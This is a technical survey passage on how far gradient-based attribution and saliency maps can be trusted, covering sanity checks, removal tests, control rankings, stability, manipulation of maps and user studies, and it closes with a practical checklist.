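*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out what prior knowledge of a model is enough for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs. The paper proves that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even if the user knows a limit on how steep it is, because the function can have that gradient at one point and bend back immediately afterwards. Gradients at a thousand inputs don't help either, since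 the function can bend back after each of them.

Gradients become informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope is *s* and changes by at most β per unit, then a step of size *d* changes the output by at least

s·d − βd²/2

For g, β is 6, so at x = 0.5, where the slope is 1, g is guaranteed to increase for every step shorter than 2s/β = 1/3. A step of exactly 1/3 returns g to its starting value, so this limit can't be raised.

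Users rarely know the limit β for a real network, and a ReLU network has none because its slope jumps at every kink. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, since an explanation can rule something out without answering the user's question. Their proofs cover only tabular data. Still, their result suggests it would be useful to report, alongside a gradient, how far the input can move before the gradient changes appreciably. This distance probably varies widely in trained models, since in the patching experiments on Pythia-410M the linear estimate was far more accurate for attention heads than for the residual stream.

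Enouen and Liu proved that the Shapley values used in SHAP, taken as functions over all inputs, can answer every question about a set of possible models only if none of those models contains interactions between features. They recommend training a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data as the original model. If it is as accurate as the original, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that data. Additive models are often as accurate on tabular data, but Enouen and Liu found them much less accurate on a bird-classification task.

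### Interactions between features

For the product x₁·x₂ at (0, 0), both gradients are 0. This is correct for each feature alone, since changing either one by any amount has no effect. But changing both to 1 raises the output by 1, which the gradients don't show. At (1, 1), gradient × input assigns 1 to each feature, so the attributions sum to twice the output, as they did for f = ab. Integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each feature.

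It would be natural to conclude from these scores that removing one feature costs half the output. The table compares three functions that are all 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1):

| Function | Integrated gradients at (1, 1) | Plain gradients at (1, 1) | Drop when one feature goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

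The product needs both features, the average uses each separately, and the last function needs only one feature, which can be either. Integrated gradients gives all three functions the same scores, and so do Shapley values, which divide each joint effect equally among the features involved. The plain gradient matches the drop in output from removing one feature here, but only because each function is linear in each feature when the other is fixed.

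This matters for text, where equal scores for "not" and "good" could mean that each word is mildly negative or that the two are negative only together. The mixed second derivative distinguishes the three functions, with values of 1, 0 and −1. Running the model with each feature removed and then with both removed also shows whether the features interact, and it works for large changes.

### Logits that shift together

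The gradients of a classifier's logits may give no information about its predictions. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it also adds that function's gradient to each logit's gradient. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes that a network could have almost any logit gradients without its predictions changing.

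Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits f(x) = x and 0. Adding 3x − 3x² to both logits changes them to g(x) = 4x − 3x² and 3x − 3x², and leaves the class probabilities the same for every x. At x = 1, both classifiers give the first class a probability of 73%, but the slope of its logit is +1 in the original and −2 in the modified one. Raising x makes the first class more likely in both, so the slope of −2 has the wrong sign.

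Using a log-probability or a difference between two logits as the target solves this problem, because the added function cancels. At x = 1, both classifiers have a slope of 0.27 for the log-probability and 1 for the logit difference.

A change too small for any user to notice can greatly alter a gradient. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) to one logit changes the logit difference by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. Averaging gradients over enough nearby inputs removes most of such a ripple. Another problem is that the gradient of the log-probability becomes very small when a prediction is confident. In a two-class model, it equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability. At p = 0.9999, it is 10,000 times smaller than the gradient of the logit difference, and noise can easily hide it. The logit difference avoids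 this shrinkage, so it is the better target for confident predictions.

Gradient maps from ordinary classifiers often outline the object, which is puzzling if logit gradients can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. Its gradient would then show how to make the image more typical, which would involve the object. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with an extra objective that made the logits better measures of typicality. The gradient maps became cleaner and better at identifying pixels the network did not need, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Training with the opposite objective made the maps worse.

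One experiment used the maps from each of these networks to choose which pixels to remove from the standard network's input. The maps from the network with more typical logits predicted the standard network's behaviour better than the standard network's own gradients did. So a map can look sensible, and even predict which pixels are dispensable, because it reflects what the images look like rather than how this particular classifier works.

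### Whether bright pixels mark the evidence

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with large gradients carry the information that determines the class. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two versions of each dataset, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest-ranked. They then trained new networks on each version. If the assumption holds, the networks trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

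For ordinary networks, the results varied:

- On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), the highest-ranked pixels were more useful, as expected.
- On Fashion-MNIST, the ranking was no better than a random one for most numbers of pixels.
- On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful whenever the new networks saw less than 40% of each image.

The ranking worked much better for networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, which uses images with small changes designed to fool the network. On house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, the accuracy gap between the two versions was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points larger than for ordinary networks. Training against larger changes widened the gap further on all four datasets.

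This test is indirect, because a new network may use different pixels from the original. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a meaningless square pattern in the other half. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the square as well as the digit, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

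Shah and colleagues explain this as *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, ordinary networks stopped highlighting the square. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting, where a very wide network with one hidden layer classifies inputs whose signal appears in one of several positions. In the solution they analyse, the gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can appear and zero elsewhere.

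In these cases, the gradient correctly shows that the output would change if something appeared in the other half of the image, but it doesn't show what produced the current output. In a noise-free version of the simplified data, the unused positions contain zeros, so gradient × input would attribute the output entirely to the actual signal. This wouldn't necessarily work for the images with digits, because the lines of the square pattern aren't zero.

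A feature can also get a high score when it carries no information about the answer by itself. Suppose one sensor reads signal plus noise, a second reads only the noise, and a model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the signal is 5 and the noise is 2, gradient × input gives 7 to the first sensor and −2 to the second. The second reading is unrelated to the signal, but the model uses it to cancel the noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give importance to such *suppressor variables*. The scores describe the model correctly, but they do not show that the second sensor predicts the signal.

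Even when a map marks the right place, it doesn't show why the network responds to it. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace of each heartbeat. The network might be responding to the wave's height, shape or timing. To find out which, we would have to change each separately and run the network again.

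### Correlated features and retrained models

Some users want to learn about the world rather than about one model, for instance which measurements predict a disease. Correlated features make this difficult. If two columns of a table always hold the same value, a model that computes x₁ and a model that computes x₂ make identical predictions on the data. Attribution correctly gives all the credit to the first column for the first model and to the second column for the second.

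*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) turns this observation into a theorem with a computer-checked proof. The theorem concerns three desirable properties of a ranking of features by overall importance. A ranking is *faithful* if it agrees with the scores in a model, *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model, and *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients. The theorem is that no ranking has all three properties if, for two correlated features, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second.

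A complete ranking has to place one of the two features higher, and a stable ranking has to place the same feature higher for every model. But one of the models relies more on the other feature, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

The result therefore rests mainly on the assumption that training can produce models with opposite feature rankings. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable when features are interchangeable and training involves randomness. In their analysis of boosted decision trees, two such features swap ranks in half of all pairs of retrained models. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For neural networks, the result depends on whether training tends to favour one feature in each correlated group.

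The theorem doesn't apply to a heat map for a single prediction, and it doesn't rule out a ranking that is entirely faithful to one fixed model. It holds regardless of how the scores are computed, so switching from SHAP to integrated gradients wouldn't avoid it. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and treating interchangeable features as tied. This is sensible for someone studying the data, but the average may not match any individual model. A bank that has to explain a rejected loan needs the scores for the model it used to make the decision.

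The electrocardiogram study found similar instability in maps for individual predictions. Networks trained on the same data from different random seeds were all accurate, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. For normal heart rhythm, which should depend on only a few parts of the signal, the correlation was 0.57. The study connects this to the axiom of implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function, and equally accurate networks can compute different ones. The low correlation could mean that the networks rely on different parts of the heartbeat, or that the maps are noisy. Deleting the parts highlighted in each network's map and measuring the effect on that network's output would help distinguish between these explanations.

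## Testing an attribution before relying on it

Deleting the features that a map highlights is one way to test its *faithfulness*, or how closely it matches what the model's output depends on. Other tests randomise the model's weights, compare the scores with rankings that involve no trained model, or repeat the explanation under slightly different conditions. Any of these tests can give a wrong result, so a user needs several. Randomising the weights is a good first test because it takes little computation and can rule out a method altogether. For integrated gradients, it makes sense to check the completeness gap even earlier, because a numerical error would carry over into every later test.

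### Randomising the weights and the labels

An explanation of a trained network should change if you replace the network's weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests.

The *model randomisation test* randomises a trained network's weights one layer after another, from the output back to the input, and compares each new map with the original map of the same image. A variant randomises only a single layer. The *data randomisation test* shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about which images belong to which class, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

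They used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the scores with their signs
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch
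- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in a map

The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed. On the digits with shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of each digit. On Inception, however, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals by SSIM as those of guided backpropagation, so the conclusion that Grad-CAM passed depends on the other evidence.

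After several stages of randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird, and three of the four measures showed their similarity to the original maps. But the fourth, signed rank correlation, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Multiplying the gradient by the input explains why the two maps can correlate strongly in absolute value but weakly when signs are kept. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1), and suppose the gradients are (2, −1, 3, −2) in the trained network and (−1, 4, −2, −3) in a random one. Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 3, −2) and (0, 0, −2, −3). Both maps highlight the last two pixels. The ordinary correlation between the maps is 0.85 for absolute values but only 0.13 for signed values.

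Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its output looked much like some of the saliency maps. A person who recognises a bird in a saliency map may therefore take its outline as evidence about the network when it came from the photograph itself.

### When a randomisation test misleads

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped introduce integrated gradients, attributed the method's apparent failure on the test to dropping the signs of the scores and including pixels that score zero because they match the baseline. When they kept the signs and left out those pixels, the scores from random and trained networks were uncorrelated. However, a heat map that shows only absolute values still fails the test.

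The multiplier matters less for text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran integrated gradients with and without the multiplier (x − x′). On Inception, leaving it out almost halved the SSIM after randomisation. On BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the maps became dissimilar either way, with a median cosine similarity near zero. A token's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding entries, and the positive and negative products tend to cancel instead of tracing a visible shape. The researchers checked only about ten examples, but their advice to compare maps with and without the multiplier is easy to follow.

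The result also depends on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit and another the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked clearly different.

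So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, at least when the alternative is an entirely different object. Yona and Greenfeld judged this mainly by looking at example maps, which is weaker evidence than a score over many images. The method is still risky to use on an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, because it needs a specially designed task to pass the test.

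Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem, which is that noise passes. If a method returned random scores for every image, its maps before and after randomisation would have nothing in common. They proved that uncorrelated maps bring the expected SSIM down to at most

C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch and C is a small constant. For maps scaled from 0 to 1 with variances of 0.04 and the usual constant of 0.0009, this is about 0.01. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from its noisiness.

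A faithful map may also stay similar after layers are randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, because the network's skip connections carry values around the layer. The explanation should then barely change. Lower layers can also keep the map similar. If they don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the lake affect the output.

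Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed into a unit with random weights, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

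Whether an attribution passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network's built-in attribution map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative scores, because they all point in roughly the same direction. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and found that the ranking hardly changed for SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG correlation about 0.99, but SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56.

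We can randomise the whole network, explain about 100 inputs with both the original and the randomised network, and compute the signed rank correlation and the overlap of the top-scoring 10%. The method fails if the overlap stays well above 10%. For a method without signs, we have to rely mainly on the overlap. The data randomisation test requires training a new network, so it is worth running only if the claim concerns what the model learned from its labels.

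### Removing the highlighted features

Passing a randomisation test shows that the map depends on the weights, but the map could still mark the wrong features. Removal tests check whether the marked features affect the trained model's output. For a *deletion curve*, we remove features one step at a time, highest-scoring first, and record the output after each step. An *insertion curve* starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the highest-scoring features first. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

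Suppose an image has four patches and the classifier's confidence is 0.9. Removing the patches one at a time in the order the attribution map ranks them lowers the confidence to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Removing them in random order lowers it to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on average. The areas under these two curves are 0.30 and 0.50, and the smaller area for the map's order shows that it does better than chance. If the areas were equal, the map would have failed the test. Recording the confidence each time another 5% of an image is removed, from 0% to 100%, takes 21 forward passes per curve.

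The deletion test gives correct maps poor scores when the evidence is redundant, because removing one of two sufficient cues barely changes the output. The insertion test handles this case better, since adding either cue alone restores the output.

Removal and randomisation tests can also disagree. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs with patches from a blurred copy. Replacing the regions chosen by guided backpropagation, which does badly under randomisation, lowered the output more than replacing those chosen by the plain gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. They see this as evidence against using randomisation to rank methods. Another possibility is that blurring mainly destroys edges, so any map that marks strong edges would do well. Running an edge detector through the same test would help distinguish between these explanations.

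The main objection to deletion tests is that masked inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Black squares on a photograph may confuse a classifier regardless of what they cover. The test then measures how the model reacts to the squares as well as how much it relied on the pixels they cover.

### Retraining after removal

*Remove and retrain* (ROAR), described in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), tries to solve this by training a new network on images with pixels already removed. We score the pixels of every image in the dataset, replace the highest-scoring fraction with an uninformative value, train the network on the modified images and measure its accuracy. A large drop means that the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones lack. Because training is random, the paper uses five training runs for each method and each fraction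 removed, so comparing three methods at five fractions takes 75 runs.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With the rankings from integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM's ranking did much better. The paper suggests that the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps may explain part of its lead, since the paper's own method caught up when its maps were smoothed.

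*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) confirms a bias of this kind, finding that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps, as does ROAD, a related benchmark that fills in removed pixels more naturally. This is probably because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so removing scattered pixels destroys less information than removing one solid region.

The holes can also carry information. If the removed pixels trace the outline of a 7, a retrained network can recognize the 7 from the shape of the gap, so its accuracy stays high even though the map was correct. Redundant features are also a problem for ROAR, since accuracy may not fall until all the copies are removed.

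The more important limitation for most users, which *GANMEX* (2020) points out, is that ROAR measures retrained models. It therefore indicates how well a method finds informative features in a dataset rather than how well it explains the current model. This makes ROAR suitable for researchers who compare methods, but someone with one model to explain is better served by a deletion curve with a carefully chosen replacement.

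### How the replacement changes the verdict

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much a test of saliency maps depends on how image patches are removed. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant) and tested several kinds of saliency map on 116 scans. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: black far below the normal range, white far above it, or the lowest intensity in that scan. The fourth, *attention masking*, excludes the patch from the computation inside the transformer.

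The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The last three methods are related to Grad-CAM and combine gradients with attention weights or internal activations.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
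| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Every method in the table clearly beat a random order with attention masking, but with black patches the best method was only 0.009 better than random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The values in the black column are also close to one third, the average confidence expected from a three-way guess. The black patches apparently wiped out the prediction almost at once, wherever they were.

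Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the protocol, but only the distance from the random order changed reliably. The order of the top two also varied, but their confidence intervals overlapped under every replacement, so those swaps could be chance. Someone who tested only with black patches might have discarded two good methods, and would not have noticed that the test was broken if they had also left out the random order.

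They also found that a method has an advantage if its map targets one class. Attention weights are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM starts from one class's score. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. A comparison between class-specific and general maps therefore partly measures whether the method was given the class to explain.

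The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the study covers one task and one architecture, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. Attention masking also works only for transformers. For other models, running the test with two different replacements and a random order gives some protection against misleading results. If the map beats random order with one replacement and loses with the other, the test is inconclusive.

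### Control rankings

A random ranking is the weakest control. A stricter one is a ranking that looks plausible but doesn't use the trained model, such as one based on pixel brightness, an edge detector or the scores from an untrained network. If the attribution does no better than this stricter control, the test gives no evidence that the attribution reflects what the model learned in training.

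*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) applied several such controls to a cancer classifier. The network identified 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes, with 93.1% accuracy on test data. Gradient × input gave high scores to well-known tissue markers, including *KLK3* for the prostate and *ALB* for the liver. Its high-scoring genes also had 54 significant matches with known biological signatures, compared with none for the plain gradient and an average of 14.9 for random sets of genes with similar activity levels.

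Rankings from untrained networks also produced significant matches that fit the right tissues, and so did a simple ranking of genes by average activity, so these results are weaker evidence that the explanation was sound than they would normally be. Gradient × input multiplies an untrained network's random gradients by gene activity, so the most active genes tend to rank highest. In liver tissue those include genes that make liver proteins, so the matches reflected real biology in the data, not anything the network had learned about cancer.

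Removal told the rankings apart. Grundy replaced the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured the drop in the classification margin, in logits:

| Source of the ranking | Drop in margin |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient × input | 28.6 |
| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average gene activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar activity | less than 1 |

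Gradient × input looks far better than random genes, but its advantage over an untrained network is 8.7 logits, or about 30% of the total drop. Only that difference reflects what this classifier learned, and a study with only the random control would have overstated it by a factor of three.

Replacing genes tests contribution, but the plain gradient measures sensitivity, so its result doesn't mean its scores are wrong. A fair test would change every gene by the same small amount.

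The gap between an attribution method and its control is sometimes wider. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared layer-wise relevance propagation with a ranking by raw gene activity and found that the relevance scores recovered marker genes better. For one task, the scores also matched the known markers more closely when the model's prediction was correct. Agreement with known markers tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, so a removal test is still needed.

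The same idea works for text, where we can rank words by rarity or by their position in the prompt. We can also plant a cue by adding a small mark to the training images of one class. If removing the mark changes the model's prediction, the map should highlight the mark.

### Stability across settings and retrained models

*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) considers it crucial that an attribution change little when a small change to the input doesn't affect the decision. To test this, we add slight noise to copies of an input, keep the copies whose output stays almost the same, and compare their top-scoring features with those of the original. If the top features change from copy to copy, the map can't support a claim about any one of them. A method that returned the same map for every input would pass this test, which is the reverse of the randomisation test's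 weakness.

The method's settings also need testing. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that many attribution methods are highly sensitive to their settings, and that even a new random seed can produce a different explanation. Average accuracy over a dataset did not show this, because errors can shift from one image to another without changing the average. SmoothGrad, LIME and expected gradients all involve sampling, so it is worth running them twice before interpreting the map.

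Retraining also changes maps, as it did for the electrocardiogram networks. Grundy's marker sets from different random initialisations had an average Jaccard index (the number of shared genes divided by the number that appear in either set) of 0.23, so two sets of equal size would share about 37% of their genes. Sets from different model configurations had an index of 0.20, or about a third in common.

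By another measure, gene rankings look fairly stable overall. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) trained networks on gene data with several seeds and measured how much each gene's percentile rank varied. For ordinary integrated gradients, the typical standard deviation was about 0.1, compared with the 0.278 expected from unrelated rankings. But a shift of ten percentile points is enough to move a gene from the top 1% to the top 10%, so the short list of top genes, which is usually what people publish, can keep changing even when the overall ranking is stable. The two studies also used different models and data, so their results don't contradict each other.

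### Fragile maps and deliberate manipulation

Someone can also change a saliency map on purpose. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2017 that barely visible changes to an image can alter its map while the predicted class stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that such changes can make the map match one chosen in advance, and they traced the problem to the curvature of the model's output.

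A small change to the input can change a gradient map substantially while barely changing the output. The second-order expansion used for attribution patching explains why. A small input change *d* changes the output by about g · d + ½ dᵀHd, where *g* is the gradient and *H* is again the Hessian, and it changes the gradient by about Hd. If *d* is at right angles to *g*, the first term is zero, so the change in the output shrinks with the square of *d*, while the change in the map shrinks only in proportion to *d*. For example, f = x₁ + 50x₂² has the gradient (1, 0) at (1, 0). Moving x₂ to 0.02 raises the output only from 1 to 1.02, but the gradient becomes (1, 2), so the second feature goes from irrelevant to most important in the map.

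Images allow many such changes. Shifting each of a photograph's 150,528 values by one step out of 255 is invisible, but together the shifts form a vector of length √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.5. Almost all directions in that space are nearly at right angles to the gradient. Integrated gradients is barely affected by such a change in the small example, where a zero baseline gives scores of 1 and 0.02. But completeness fixes only the total, so in a larger network credit can still move from one feature to another.

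A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so all its curvature sits at the kinks. Take f = x₁ + 2 · ReLU(x₂). When x₂ goes from −0.01 to 0.01, its gradient jumps from 0 to 2 and the output rises by only 0.02. The standard defence replaces ReLU with a smooth version called softplus when computing the explanation:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and a smaller β makes the rise more gradual. With β = 10, the gradient for x₂ goes from 0.95 to 1.05 over the same step. For a single ReLU, switching to softplus gives the same slope as averaging the ReLU's slope over inputs with logistic noise of scale 1/β. SmoothGrad also averages gradients over noisy inputs, so it provides a similar defence without changing the network.

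Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that smoothing Inception's ReLU and pooling layers also made the scores better at predicting how its output responds to small random changes. But the scores then come from a slightly different model. At z = 0, softplus with β = 10 outputs 0.07 where ReLU outputs 0, and such differences add up over many layers. Before using the smoothed gradients, we should check that the smoothed network still gives nearly the same output as the original.

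Smoothing also can't remove curvature that extends over a wide region. For the function x₁ + 50x₂², the gradient at the point (1, 0.02) is (1, 2), and averaging over symmetric noise leaves it unchanged. The model's sensitivity changes around that point, and a stable map would hide the change. Adversarial training changes the model instead of the explanation, and Bansal and colleagues found that explanations of adversarially trained classifiers depended less on the explanation method's settings.

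The owner of a model can make its attributions misleading by changing its weights rather than its inputs. Heo, Joo and Moon showed in 2019 that fine-tuning can make an image classifier produce misleading maps with little loss of accuracy. To see how this is possible, suppose a lender's table has redundant columns for card debt, mortgage debt and their total, and the model computes −3 · total. Adding 3 · (total − card − mortgage) changes no prediction for a real applicant, because the expression in brackets is always zero. But the gradients for the three columns change from (0, 0, −3) to (−3, −3, 0), so the total appears unused.

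Smoothing doesn't help against this, because both versions are linear. Changing the columns together is more informative. If an applicant's card debt rises by 1, the total also rises by 1, and the output falls by 3 in both versions. An auditor who expects manipulation should change the inputs in realistic ways like this and run the deployed model on them, instead of relying on a map the owner supplies.

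### Whether maps help the people who use them

A faithful attribution map can still be useless to its reader. Researchers can test its usefulness directly by asking people to predict what the model will do, with and without the map.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,150 participants recruited online. In one part, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves after training on photographs chosen to give it a bias. Participants saw five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. During the practice phase, one group saw an attribution map, another saw no map, and a third saw a control map that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the model. People with the control map did worse than people with no map, so a map that merely follows the image can do harm. This is a practical reason to run the randomisation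 test first.

Evidence from experts is more limited. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts worked with a model that explained its decisions through named concepts, which they could correct. Their accuracy was 75% without saliency maps and 81.7% with them (one-tailed p = 0.09). The sample was too small for statistical significance, according to the paper. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 590 answers per group if every answer were independent. At 20 answers per person, each group would need at least 30 people, and more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be correlated.

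Other studies measure something easier. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision whether a map gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants heat maps of images with at least two objects and asked which class the model was focusing on. The question about class has a correct answer, so it can at least show whether people can read the map. Trust is a poor measure of a map's quality because a good map of a bad model should lower trust.

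None of these studies shows that gradient maps reliably help people catch a model's errors. An organisation that wants to use maps for this purpose should run its own trial on cases that include errors, with one comparison group that gets no map and another that gets a control map. It should measure how often people reject wrong predictions and how often they reject correct ones.

### Checklist

1. Write down the claim before looking at the map. If it concerns a particular change to the input, make that change and run the model, since the impossibility theorem limits what complete scores can show.
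2. Check the numerics. Use evaluation mode and two random seeds, and for integrated gradients also look at the completeness gap.
3. Randomise all the weights. Reject the method if the top-scoring features stay the same.
4. Delete the top features using two kinds of replacement, and compare the curves with a random order. For internal components, use activation patching instead.
5. Repeat the deletion with rankings from an untrained network and from the raw input values. Report the difference from the better of the two.
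6. Add slight noise to the input and see whether the top features survive. If the claim is about the data, retrain the model and compare again.
7. If people will act on the maps, test whether the maps improve their decisions.
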